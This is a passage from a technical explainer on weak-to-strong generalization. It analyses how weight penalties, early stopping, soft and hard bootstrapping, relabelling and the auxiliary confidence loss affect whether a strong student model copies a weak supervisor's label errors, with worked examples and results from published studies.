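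They caution that training to convergence with $\mu^*$ may not be the best option, because a smaller penalty combined with a good stopping time might do better. However, an argument from Ali and colleagues seems to rule this out on average over the true weights. If the noise and the true weights are Gaussian, ridge regression with $\mu^*$ is the Bayes estimator, so no method has a lower expected error. Ridge with a preset stopping time depends linearly on the labels, so its expected error depends only on means and variances, and the same ranking holds without the Gaussian assumption. In the simulation, the best stopped students were about as good as the converged student with $\mu^*$, as expected from this argument.

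For a particular true rule, combining a penalty with early stopping can still give a lower error than training to convergence. In the example with two directions, the best converged student has an error of 0.115, while stopping at the right time gives 0.061 with $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.051 with no penalty.

Random noise in $n$ labels shifts the fitted weight by an amount with variance $\tau^2/(n\lambda)$, so it does the most damage where the inputs vary least. The ideal share to learn is then $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu^*)$, so one penalty suits every direction. A supervisor's mistakes may instead be systematic. If its weight in a direction is off by a systematic error of variance $\delta^2$, the ideal penalty there is $\lambda\delta^2/\sigma^2$. This can differ between directions, so a single $\mu$ may not be right for all of them.

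### Supervisors with too weak a penalty

The critical penalty also affects whether a student can beat its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

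The outcome depends first on the supervisor's penalty. If it is at or above its own best value, which is $\mu^*$ for the supervisor's data, the student can never do better than the supervisor. If it is below, there are two cases:

- A student with more examples than features beats the supervisor with any penalty between zero and some threshold.
- A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and for some combinations of noise and sample size no penalty works.

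The first case is easy to understand when the student has unlimited data, because the student's penalty $\mu$ then multiplies each of the supervisor's weights by $1/(1+\mu)$. If the supervisor's own penalty was too weak, it has learned too much noise, and shrinking its weights corrects part of that. If the supervisor has already shrunk its weights enough, shrinking them further only removes signal.

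This student trains to convergence, so the developer doesn't have to choose a stopping time. But the developer must still know that the supervisor's penalty was too weak, and roughly by how much.

Moniri and Hassani also studied a student with a lighter penalty along one direction, which represents something the student learned in pretraining. The closer this direction is to the true rule, the lower the student's error. If it is close enough, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. In simulations with such a supervisor, students beat the supervisor for some penalties when the direction was highly correlated with the true rule, but never when the correlation was low.

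This mechanism seems more relevant to large pretrained models than uniform shrinkage does. In the example with two directions, the outcome depended entirely on whether the true pattern had the larger eigenvalue. Good pretraining could give the true pattern the larger eigenvalue, but it could also make the supervisor's error easy to learn.

### Supervisors with too few features

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of weakness. The supervisor and student are both random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks that keep a random first layer and train only the output weights. The supervisor has the best possible output weights, so all of its error comes from having too few features. The student is much wider, is trained without a penalty on its weights, and needs early stopping to outperform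 the supervisor.

Oliveira and Paquette used the same setup to calculate how much a well-chosen stopping time can reduce the student's error. They split that error into a part that shrinks as the student learns the true pattern and a part that grows as it copies the irregularities of the supervisor's random features. For a target with a single component that the supervisor can represent, the lowest student error is on the order of the square of the supervisor's error. For example, with inputs in 100 dimensions, a supervisor with an error of around 1% could produce a student with an error of around 0.01%, ignoring constant factors.

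The student gets this gain only if training stops after it has learned the target and before it starts to learn the components at the limit of the supervisor's capacity. Early stopping can't recover any part of the target that lies beyond that limit. In one of their examples, the student therefore improves on its supervisor by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the stopping time with a penalty on both models. Each model has a limited number of features, and the supervisor trains on a finite number of noisy true labels. They asked whether the student's error can fall at a faster power-law rate than the supervisor's as the number of true labels grows.

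The student's error cannot decline faster with more data than the supervisor's if the supervisor already has the best penalty and width for its data. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise, a student with a suitable penalty, width and number of examples can always achieve a faster decline. It may even reach the best rate possible for any method when the supervisor's own error doesn't shrink with more data. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from missing part of the target, the student can still improve the rate in some cases, but only if it is wider than the supervisor.

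This is consistent with the results of Medvedev and colleagues, whose students beat supervisors that have the best possible output weights, because those supervisors have a fixed width that may be too small for the task. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, an optimal supervisor has the right settings, including width.

They also found that when the student has a practically unlimited number of weak labels, its penalty stops mattering and its number of features has to be right instead. This is partly because their loss adds up the errors of all examples, so more examples outweigh a penalty of fixed size. A penalty that grew with the number of examples would keep its effect.

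| Analysis | Source of the supervisor's error | What the developer must tune for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Too few features | Stopping time |
| Moniri and Hassani, uniform penalty | Noise, with too weak a penalty | Penalty |
| Moniri and Hassani, lighter penalty in one direction | Noise | Penalty, plus a direction close to the true rule |
| Wu and colleagues | Noise or too few features | Penalty, number of features and number of examples |

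None of these analyses shows that a penalty can replace the stopping time for a given supervisor without tuning. Wu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't directly capture early stopping. In each case, the right value depends on the noise, the target or the supervisor's training, and a developer without true labels would have to estimate these.

### Weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates in language models

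Burns and colleagues tried several standard regularizers on their language models, hoping to keep the students from imitating the weak labels. Stronger weight decay did not significantly improve results, and neither did dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's activations at each training step. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a matrix of low rank, didn't help at any rank they tried.

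They describe these results in a few sentences and don't give accuracy curves, so readers can't tell whether the regularizers left the whole curve unchanged or reduced both the decline and the peak, as the penalty of 0.3 does in the example with two directions.

If imitation causes the decline, as they argue, the linear model suggests why each of these regularizers might do little to prevent it.

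Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In the ridge analyses, training also starts at zero, so the penalty acts only on what the student has learned from the labels. A fine-tuned language model starts from its pretrained weights, and weight decay shrinks those too. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a common form of weight decay shrinks every weight by one millionth of its value per step. Over 5,000 steps, this would remove about 0.5% of the pretrained weights and at most about 0.5% of what the student had learned from the weak labels. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would be closer to the ridge analyses.

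In linear regression, dropout has the same average effect as a ridge penalty that grows with the variance of each feature. If the features are uncorrelated and dropout removes 10% of them at each step, the student ends up with 90% of the best-fitting weight in every direction. It learns 90% of both the true pattern and the supervisor's error, so dropout doesn't favour either. This scaling wouldn't change the answers of a classifier that compares the output with zero. Dropout has more complicated effects in a deep network, but this calculation gives no reason to expect it to filter out systematic errors.

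LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far the weights can move in those directions. In the example with two directions, the supervisor has a single output, so its weights form a matrix with one row. Such a matrix has rank one, so the lowest possible LoRA rank is enough to copy both the true pattern and the error. A low rank would help only if the supervisor's errors were more complex than the task.

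It is unclear how far any linear analysis applies to these models. Moniri and Hassani note that fine-tuning a large pretrained model often changes its internal features very little, and a linear model is then a fair approximation. But they also point out that Burns and colleagues obtained much larger gains by updating the features than by training only a final linear layer.

The later experiments don't settle the matter, because none involved fine-tuning a language model. Moniri and Hassani tested their formulas on simulated data, and Wu and colleagues used simulated data and MNIST. In both cases, the measured errors matched the theory well.

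## Mixing the student's own predictions into its targets

A weight penalty limits how closely the student can fit its labels, but it leaves the wrong labels in place. Mixing the student's own predictions into its targets changes the labels during training. If the student learns most of the right answers before it starts to fit the supervisor's errors, its predictions could correct some of the wrong labels.

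### Soft and hard bootstrapping

The loss is still cross-entropy, but its target is now a mixture of the weak label $q$ and the student's current prediction $s$:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,s$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the share of the target that comes from the student. In soft bootstrapping, $s$ is the student's probability $p$. In hard bootstrapping, $s$ is the hardened prediction, which is 1 if $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

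Reed, Lee and colleagues proposed both forms in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), for image recognition with wrong or missing labels. They reasoned that a wrong label usually conflicts with the labels of similar inputs, so a student that gives such labels less weight can form a more coherent picture of each class, which helps it spot more wrong labels. They warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

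Their formula puts a weight $\beta$ on the label, so $\alpha = 1-\beta$. On handwritten digits, the best values were $\alpha = 0.05$ for soft targets and $\alpha = 0.2$ for hard ones. Burns and colleagues note that their auxiliary confidence loss is a form of hard bootstrapping, with much larger mixing weights, up to 0.5 or 0.75.

### Where training settles if each example has its own logit

If the student can change its logit for one training example without affecting any other, the loss formula alone determines where training ends. In the running example, the student correctly favors class 0, giving class 1 a probability of 0.3, while the weak label for class 1 is 0.9.

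With a soft target that the gradient treats as a constant, the derivative with respect to the logit is

$$p - \big[(1-\alpha)q + \alpha p\big] = (1-\alpha)(p-q)$$

This is the plain cross-entropy derivative times a constant, so the fixed point is still $q$. With a step size of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the student's answer flips on the seventh step instead of the fourth. Lowering the learning rate would have the same effect. Optimizers such as Adam cancel most of this slowdown because they rescale updates by the typical size of recent gradients.

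The result is different if the gradient also passes through the student's prediction in the target. The loss then becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,q) + \alpha H(p)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The added term penalizes unsure predictions. Reed and colleagues point out that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to this older method, called minimum entropy regularization, although the equivalence requires the gradient to pass through the target.

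Since the derivative of $H$ with respect to the logit $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, the full derivative is

$$(1-\alpha)(p-q) - \alpha\,z\,p(1-p)$$

The second term pushes the logit away from zero, towards whichever answer the student already favours. In the running example with $\alpha = 0.5$, it reduces the pull towards the wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.21. The student still flips, and the entropy penalty then pushes it further towards the supervisor's answer, raising the fixed point from 0.9 to 0.98.

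The student can keep its answer only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.77. At 0.75, the pull at the student's starting point is 0.017, compared with 0.6 for plain cross-entropy, so the student could still have the right answer after a run of ordinary length, even though it would lose it with longer training. At 0.8, the loss has two stable fixed points, near 0.10 and just below 1, and a student that starts below about 0.36 settles at the lower one.

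Hardened predictions work at much smaller mixing weights. While the student says class 0, its own share of the target is zero, so the derivative is $p - (1-\alpha)q$ and training moves $p$ towards $(1-\alpha)q$. The student keeps its answer if and only if

$$(1-\alpha)\,q \le 0.5$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the target is 0.72. As the student's probability rises toward it and passes 0.5, its hardened prediction becomes 1 and the target jumps to 0.92. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 0.45, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 0.225. Both are below 0.5, so the student's prediction stays correct however long training lasts.

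| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Soft target, held constant | Soft target, with gradient | Hard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Each entry is the class 1 probability at which a student starting from 0.3 settles. Any value above 0.5 means the student ends up repeating the supervisor's error.

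The $\alpha$ needed to protect a student's answer depends on the supervisor's confidence. A hard target needs an $\alpha$ of only 0.17 against a weak label of 0.6, but 0.44 against a label of 0.9 and 0.5 against a hard label of 1. The value of 0.2 that worked best for Reed and colleagues is too small to protect any single answer from a hard label.

### The student's mistakes survive too

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the student in the running example would keep its answer even if the true class were 1 and the weak label were right. If every example has its own logit, no weak label can change any answer once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. The student's confidence changes, but its accuracy on the training inputs stays where it was when mixing began.

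Suppose a student's accuracy on its training inputs peaks at 80% and later falls to 74%. If mixing starts at the peak, accuracy stays at 80%, but if it starts after the fall, accuracy stays at 74%. If it starts at the first step, the student keeps the answers it gave before it learned the task. The developer therefore has to decide when to start mixing instead of when to stop training, and without true labels this is no easier.

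In practice, researchers delay the mixing. Reed and colleagues started from a network they had already trained on the noisy labels, and found that this let them put more weight on the labels and made training converge faster. Burns and colleagues raise $\alpha$ gradually from zero.

### When examples share weights

In a real network, updates from other inputs also move the logit, so an example's own target no longer determines the student's final prediction by itself. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target in the running example is 0.45 only while the student predicts class 0. If other updates push the probability above 0.5, the target jumps to 0.95, and the example then pulls the student towards the wrong answer. Conversely, correct labels on similar inputs can fix a mistake that the example's own target would have preserved.

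The earlier group of 100 examples that share a feature, 80 with correct hard labels and 20 with wrong ones, shows how mixing affects memorization. Suppose the student currently predicts the true class on all 100. Under hard bootstrapping, the target for the true class is 1 on the correctly labelled examples and $\alpha$ on the mislabelled ones. If the student uses only the shared feature, its probability for the true class settles at $0.8 + 0.2\alpha$, or 0.9 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

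At that point, each mislabelled example pushes on its own features with strength 0.4 and each correctly labelled one with strength 0.1, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 without mixing. The ratio is four to one in both cases, so the student still fits the mislabelled examples individually. But the probability of the true class on a mislabelled example now falls to $\alpha$ instead of 0, so the student stops before its answer flips if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, but goes on to reproduce the wrong label if $\alpha = 0.2$.

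Suppose the supervisor systematically mislabels 60% of sarcastic reviews, and the student can't tell the mislabelled ones from the rest. The group then acts like one example with a weak label of 0.6 for the wrong class. With plain cross-entropy, the student would eventually learn the error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the target for the wrong class is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so a student that starts with the right answer keeps it. If the supervisor mislabels 80% of these reviews, the target is 0.64 and the student learns the error, although $\alpha = 0.5$ would lower the target to 0.40.

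So a small mixing weight can help on a group where wrong labels only slightly outnumber correct ones, but only if the student starts out right on that group. If the student starts out wrong, mixing reinforces its error in the same way.

### Experiments with a fixed mixing weight

Reed and colleagues corrupted the labels of MNIST digits with a fixed permutation, so every mislabeled image of a given digit got the same wrong label. This is closer to a supervisor's systematic error than uniform random flips are. Hard bootstrapping improved accuracy considerably, while soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than plain training overall. Reed and colleagues also trained networks to recognize seven emotions in photographs of faces, where the labels are subjective. Accuracy was 85.3% with plain training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping.

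The largest gain came in detecting people in images where many people were unlabeled. Average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft targets and 44.6% with hard ones. An existing rule that dropped the four most confident predictions from the loss reached 44.1%. Dropping a prediction from the loss is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 1$ for it and holding its soft target constant. In a broader test with 200 object categories, the gain from bootstrapping was only half a point.

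These experiments compare accuracy across losses and noise levels, so they show that bootstrapping can help, but not how it changes the decline during training. Liu and colleagues found smaller effects in a later benchmark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They tested symmetric noise, which changes labels uniformly at random, and asymmetric noise, which changes labels depending on their class. The results at 40% noise are test accuracies with standard deviations over five draws of the noise.

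| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 81.88 ± 0.29 | 82.23 ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Asymmetric | 80.11 ± 1.44 | 81.21 ± 1.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 48.20 ± 0.65 | 47.66 ± 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric | 42.74 ± 0.61 | 45.12 ± 0.57 |

Only the 2.4-point gain in the last row is clearly larger than the variation between draws. Liu and colleagues ran bootstrapping themselves but took the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper, so differences of a few tenths of a point could also come from the training setup. A bigger gain was possible, since generalized cross-entropy, another loss for noisy labels, reached 87.13% on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

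EleutherAI tried the version with an entropy penalty on a language model, Llama 3 8B, and did not find it convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. The same was true of a loss that skipped every example on which the student was already confident. Skipping an example keeps its label from changing the student's answer, even when the label would have corrected a mistake.

### A separate mixing weight for each example

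Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They measured sensitivity to training length directly by reporting both the best accuracy during training, which corresponds to ground-truth stopping, and the accuracy after the last epoch. Their static versions of the mixing used Reed and colleagues' weights of 0.05 and 0.2, while their dynamic versions gave each example its own weight.

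| Loss | Best, 50% noise | Last, 50% noise | Best, 80% noise | Last, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.8 | 55.9 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| Static soft | 84.8 | 55.9 | 67.8 | 24.8 |
| Static hard | 84.8 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 25.7 |
| Dynamic soft | 84.8 | 57.0 | 67.8 | 27.8 |
| Dynamic hard | 84.8 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 64.2 |

The static losses did almost nothing to prevent the decline, as expected from the fixed points, because with hard labels and $\alpha = 0.2$ the label still makes up 80% of the target. The identical best accuracies at 50% noise suggest that the peak came before the mixing had any effect. In separate, longer runs, mixing began only at epoch 105, and the best accuracy with static bootstrapping again exactly matched that of cross-entropy at 20%, 50% and 80% noise.

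The dynamic weights rely on the fact that networks fit correct labels before random ones, so mislabelled examples have a higher loss for a while. After each epoch, Arazo and colleagues:

- compute the plain cross-entropy loss of every training example and rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1;
- fit a mixture of two beta distributions to them, one for low losses and one for high losses;
- set each example's $\alpha$ to the probability that its loss belongs to the high group.

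The student trains mostly on the label when an example's loss is low ($\alpha$ near 0) and mostly on its own prediction when the loss is high ($\alpha$ near 1). Labels therefore lose influence only where a high loss suggests the label is wrong, whereas a single high mixing weight for all examples would also suppress the correct labels.

With hard targets, this cut the decline at 80% noise from 42.5 points to 7.5 and raised the peak. At 50% noise, accuracy still fell by almost 20 points. With soft targets, dynamic weights made little difference. If no gradient flows through the soft target, the weak label is the fixed point of training, even at $\alpha = 0.9$.

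Arazo and colleagues removed most of the remaining decline by adding mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Accuracy then peaked at 92.0% and ended at 91.9% with 50% noise, and the corresponding figures with 80% noise were 86.8% and 86.6%. With mixup alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 87.1% to 77.6% with 50% noise, and from 71.6% to 46.7% with 80%. But the combination lowers accuracy when the labels are good. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, its accuracy peaked at 70.3% and ended at 66.2%, compared with 76.1% and 75.9% for cross-entropy.

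When $\alpha$ is high on most examples, the targets come mainly from the network's own predictions, so the network can reach a low loss by giving every input the same answer. To discourage this, Arazo and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the average prediction over a batch moves away from equal shares for all classes. Burns and colleagues' adaptive threshold also guards against this collapse by putting half of each batch in each class.

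The penalty wasn't enough at 90% noise, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, about chance for ten classes. Moving gradually from soft to hard targets, together with blends that gave less weight to images with suspect labels, raised peak accuracy to 69.1% and final accuracy to 68.7%, but somewhat lowered accuracy at 80% noise.

A high loss probably wouldn't identify a weak supervisor's errors as well as it identifies random ones. The loss measures only how much the student and the label disagree. In the running example it is 1.12 whether the true class is 0 or 1, so a high $\alpha$ preserves the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Once the student has learned one of the supervisor's systematic errors, the loss on those examples is low, $\alpha$ is near 0, and the targets stay close to the wrong labels.

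Arazo and colleagues saw something like this on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs whose wrong labels tend to name a similar-looking garment. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for cross-entropy and 72.23% for the best earlier method. Fine-tuning a pretrained network for a single epoch easily fit the wrong labels, which limited their noise model. They attributed this to the structure of the noise and the small learning rate. Weak-to-strong training usually has all of these features.

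*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets the weights using a classifier that predicts whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the classifier predicts that it can, the student trains on its own answer, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$. Otherwise, it trains on a weak label that the method has first smoothed across related questions. This choice doesn't rely on the loss, but the classifier is trained on questions with true answers, so the method depends on the classifier remaining accurate on harder questions.

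### Relabelling the data and training again

A developer can also finish training a student, use its predictions as new labels, and train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, instead of mixing predictions into the targets during training. EleutherAI calls this strong-to-strong training. A fresh copy that reproduced the first student exactly would match its accuracy, so even after long training the copy should end near the first student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the first student reached 80%, the fresh copy has a floor of about 80%. If the first student trained too long and fell to 74%, the floor falls to about 74% as well.

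*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that one round of retraining a model on its own predictions can increase its accuracy when the original labels contain random noise. This works because, if the classes are well separated, the model's predictions on its training data can be much more accurate than the labels it learned from. In one artificial example, test accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%.

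EleutherAI relabelled the training data twice with its Llama 3 8B students, but accuracy did not consistently improve on the original student's. There may have been little left to gain, because EleutherAI's standard setup already used early stopping on held-out weak labels and a confidence term with $\alpha = 0.5$. It also reused the same inputs in each round.

The linear model from the previous section shows why relabelling the same inputs may achieve little. Without a penalty, a fully trained linear student reproduces its predecessor exactly. With a penalty $\mu$, each round multiplies what the student has learned in a direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ again. Take the true pattern at $\lambda = 1$, the supervisor's error at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.1$:

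| Rounds of relabelling | Share of the true pattern | Share of the error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 0.258 |
| 1 | 83% | 25% | 0.093 |
| 2 | 75% | 13% | 0.077 |
| 3 | 68% | 6% | 0.104 |
| 4 | 62% | 3% | 0.145 |

At first, relabelling removes more of the error than of the true pattern, but eventually it removes both. Each student trains to convergence, so training length no longer matters. The developer has to choose the number of rounds instead, and two is best here only because of the particular eigenvalues and penalty.

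Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found the same kind of curve when each round uses fresh inputs and no penalty. They studied linear regression with more features than examples. The initial model learns from noisy labels, and every later model learns from its predecessor's predictions, with no new noise. Each model fits its labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, so it reproduces its predecessor only in the directions that its own examples cover and loses the rest. If there were at least as many examples as features, each model would reproduce its predecessor exactly.

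Noise is spread over all directions, so every round removes a good part of it. The true rule survives longer if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. Let $s$ be the variance in that direction, with a variance of 1 in all others, and let $\tau$ be the ratio of features to examples minus one. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of the true rule that remains is, on average,

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\right)^{t+1}$$

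while the error from the original noise shrinks by a factor of $1+\tau$ per round. Each round also adds a small new error, because the directions its examples cover are random.

With $s = 25$, twice as many features as examples and true weights of length 1, their formulas give the following errors:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
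| Noise variance 4 | 4.07 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

Two rounds are best in one case and three in the other. With the lower noise, five rounds leave the model worse than it was before any relabelling. If relabelling never stops, the model loses everything it learned, and its error in this example rises to 25.

Wu, Yang and Sun also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a deep image classifier. At a noise level of 0.4, test error fell over the first rounds and then rose. At 0.8, it kept falling for longer.

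They propose choosing the number of rounds without true labels by measuring how far each model's predictions are from the original noisy labels, then correcting for the initial model having been trained on them. They prove that this estimate approaches the true error plus the noise variance as the problem grows, so its lowest point marks the best round. The proof assumes independent noise with mean zero. If a weak supervisor makes a systematic error that is a linear function of the inputs, the estimate counts that error as part of the true rule and, like weak-label stopping, favours the round that best predicts the supervisor.

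Repeated relabelling also favours the strongest components of the inputs, whether or not they reflect the true pattern. With $\tau = 1$, three rounds leave 85% of a component with $s = 25$ but only 41% of one with $s = 4$. If the supervisor's error is the stronger component, relabelling removes the true pattern first. EleutherAI similarly suggests that, after many rounds, a language model student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

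Relabelling has worked better when something else, such as model size, also changes between rounds. Burns and colleagues trained a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. They call this bootstrapping too, although it involves no mixed targets. On chess puzzles, a chain with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step improved PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

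*Trust Functions* (2026) reports gains that build up from round to round. Before each student trains, a neural network uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and the student trains only on the labels that are likely to be correct. The trained student then becomes the next supervisor. In EleutherAI's two rounds, by contrast, the only new information came from the student's own predictions.

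## The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong experiments

The auxiliary confidence loss applies hard bootstrapping to language models, with a mixing weight high enough that training on one example's weak label can't by itself overturn the student's answer to that example. Burns and colleagues wanted the loss to pull the student towards what it had learned in pretraining, so that it would learn the intended task without copying its supervisor's mistakes.

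### The loss step by step

With $p$ and $q$ as before and $h$ for the student's hardened prediction, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p,h)$$

On the language tasks, each batch has 32 examples, and every update works as follows:

1. The student computes $p$ for every example in the batch.
2. The algorithm picks a threshold $t$ so that $p$ is above $t$ for exactly half of the batch.
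3. It sets $h$ to 1 for the examples above $t$ and to 0 for the rest.
4. It looks up the current $\alpha$, which rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training and then stays at its maximum. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others.
5. The optimizer takes a step that lowers $L$, treating $h$ as a constant.

The moving threshold stops the student from drifting towards the same class for every input. Suppose early in training a student gives class 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on every input. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, $h$ would be 1 for the whole batch, and the confidence term would push every prediction towards 1. A threshold at the median splits the batch instead, so the term depends on how the student ranks the inputs.

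This adds some noise. Even if both classes are equally common in the dataset, a random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 examples of each only 14% of the time. On average the split is off by 2.2 examples, so even a student that ranks every input perfectly gets the wrong $h$ on about 7% of them, or 10% with batches of 16.

Unequal classes make the errors systematic. If only 30% of inputs belong to class 1, a threshold at the median assigns $h = 1$ to half of all inputs, so at least 20% of all inputs get $h = 1$ but belong to class 0. If one of these has a correct weak label of 0.1, the target at $\alpha = 0.5$ is $0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55$, which pushes a correct answer towards the wrong class. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their language tasks, and they advise estimating the class proportions from the weak labels when the classes are unequal. Any bias the supervisor has towards one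 class then also biases the estimate.

They found that the moving threshold made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but helped a lot in a few settings. They consider it practical only for classification with few classes.

### What the warm-up decides

The warm-up determines which of the student's disagreements with its supervisor remain when the confidence loss takes effect. As with any hard bootstrapping, applying the loss too early would reinforce guesses, and applying it too late would preserve few useful disagreements.

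For a single example with its own logit and a threshold near 0.5, the student can keep an answer of class 0 once $\alpha$ reaches $1 - 0.5/q$. The warm-up schedule therefore determines when each weak label loses the power to change the student's answer:

| Weak label for class 1 | $\alpha$ needed | Share of training completed, maximum 0.5 | Share of training completed, maximum 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
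| 0.6 | 0.17 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 18% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 20% | 13% |

Labels that the supervisor is unsure about lose this power first. Confident wrong labels can harm the student for more than twice as long, although the harm ends sooner for the largest students because their $\alpha$ rises faster.

The warm-up is a share of the whole run, so its length also depends on training length. In a two-epoch run, it ends 40% of the way through the first epoch. In a ten-epoch run, it would end after two full epochs, when a student might already have passed its peak. Lengthening the run therefore delays the protection, and the loss might look less effective than it would with a warm-up of fixed length.

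### Effect on accuracy and agreement

The loss had its largest effect where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. Burns and colleagues report that, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR over the 22 language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 student trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the entire performance gap even with the smallest supervisors.

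Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training. The loss also failed to help, or reduced accuracy, on some datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. The largest students had the widest gaps and the higher maximum $\alpha$, so part of the trend with size could come from $\alpha$.

The confidence loss can be expected to help more when the gap between student and supervisor is large, because a larger share of the student's disagreements is then likely to be correct. In a two-class task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the student's lead in accuracy equals the share of inputs on which it disagrees and is right, minus the share on which it disagrees and is wrong. Suppose a student disagrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 20% of inputs. If the student is 84% accurate, it is right in 17 of every 20 disagreements.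 If it is 72% accurate, it is right in only 11 of every 20, and a loss that protects every disagreement preserves nearly as many errors as corrections.

Burns and colleagues also found that the loss considerably reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a two-class task, that happens exactly when the student is right on more than half of the inputs that its supervisor gets wrong. For example, if a supervisor labels 70 of 100 inputs correctly, and the student is right on 66 of those 70 and 18 of the other 30, the student has 84% accuracy and 78% agreement with the supervisor.

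Lower agreement between the student and its weak supervisor shows that the loss reduces imitation, as intended. The accuracy gain alone is less informative because it could also come from better optimization or from the threshold, which assumes that the classes are equal in size.

The loss helped much less when the supervisor's answers were easy to copy. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues added to every input a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain training and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 for the original tasks. The loss still helped somewhat on several tasks. The average was probably poor because the student learned to copy the supervisor's answer from the sentence during the warm-up, before $\alpha$ was high enough to matter.

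Prompting doesn't change the student's weights, so it has no stopping point to choose. Burns and colleagues tested it on seven of the tasks, with five weakly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest students, prompting did about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels or better, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. So the largest students already had much of the knowledge they needed, and damage to that knowledge from plain fine-tuning can't explain the advantage of the confidence loss.

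### Effect on the choice of checkpoint

At large gaps between the weak supervisor and the strong student, the confidence loss cut the advantage of early stopping on ground-truth labels over early stopping on weak labels from 15 points of PGR to about 5. The actual disadvantage of lacking ground-truth labels may be even smaller, because stopping on them slightly overstates accuracy.

The confidence loss can reduce this shortfall in accuracy in two ways. It can flatten the accuracy curve, so that a badly chosen checkpoint loses less accuracy, and it can help weak-label stopping select the better checkpoint. In the earlier example with 100 held-out inputs, the early checkpoint had 80% accuracy and 82% agreement. Suppose that with the confidence loss the later checkpoint is right on 68 of the 70 inputs the supervisor labels correctly and on 15 of the 30 it mislabels. Accuracy and agreement are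 then both 83%. Weak-label stopping still selects the later checkpoint, which is now also the more accurate one.

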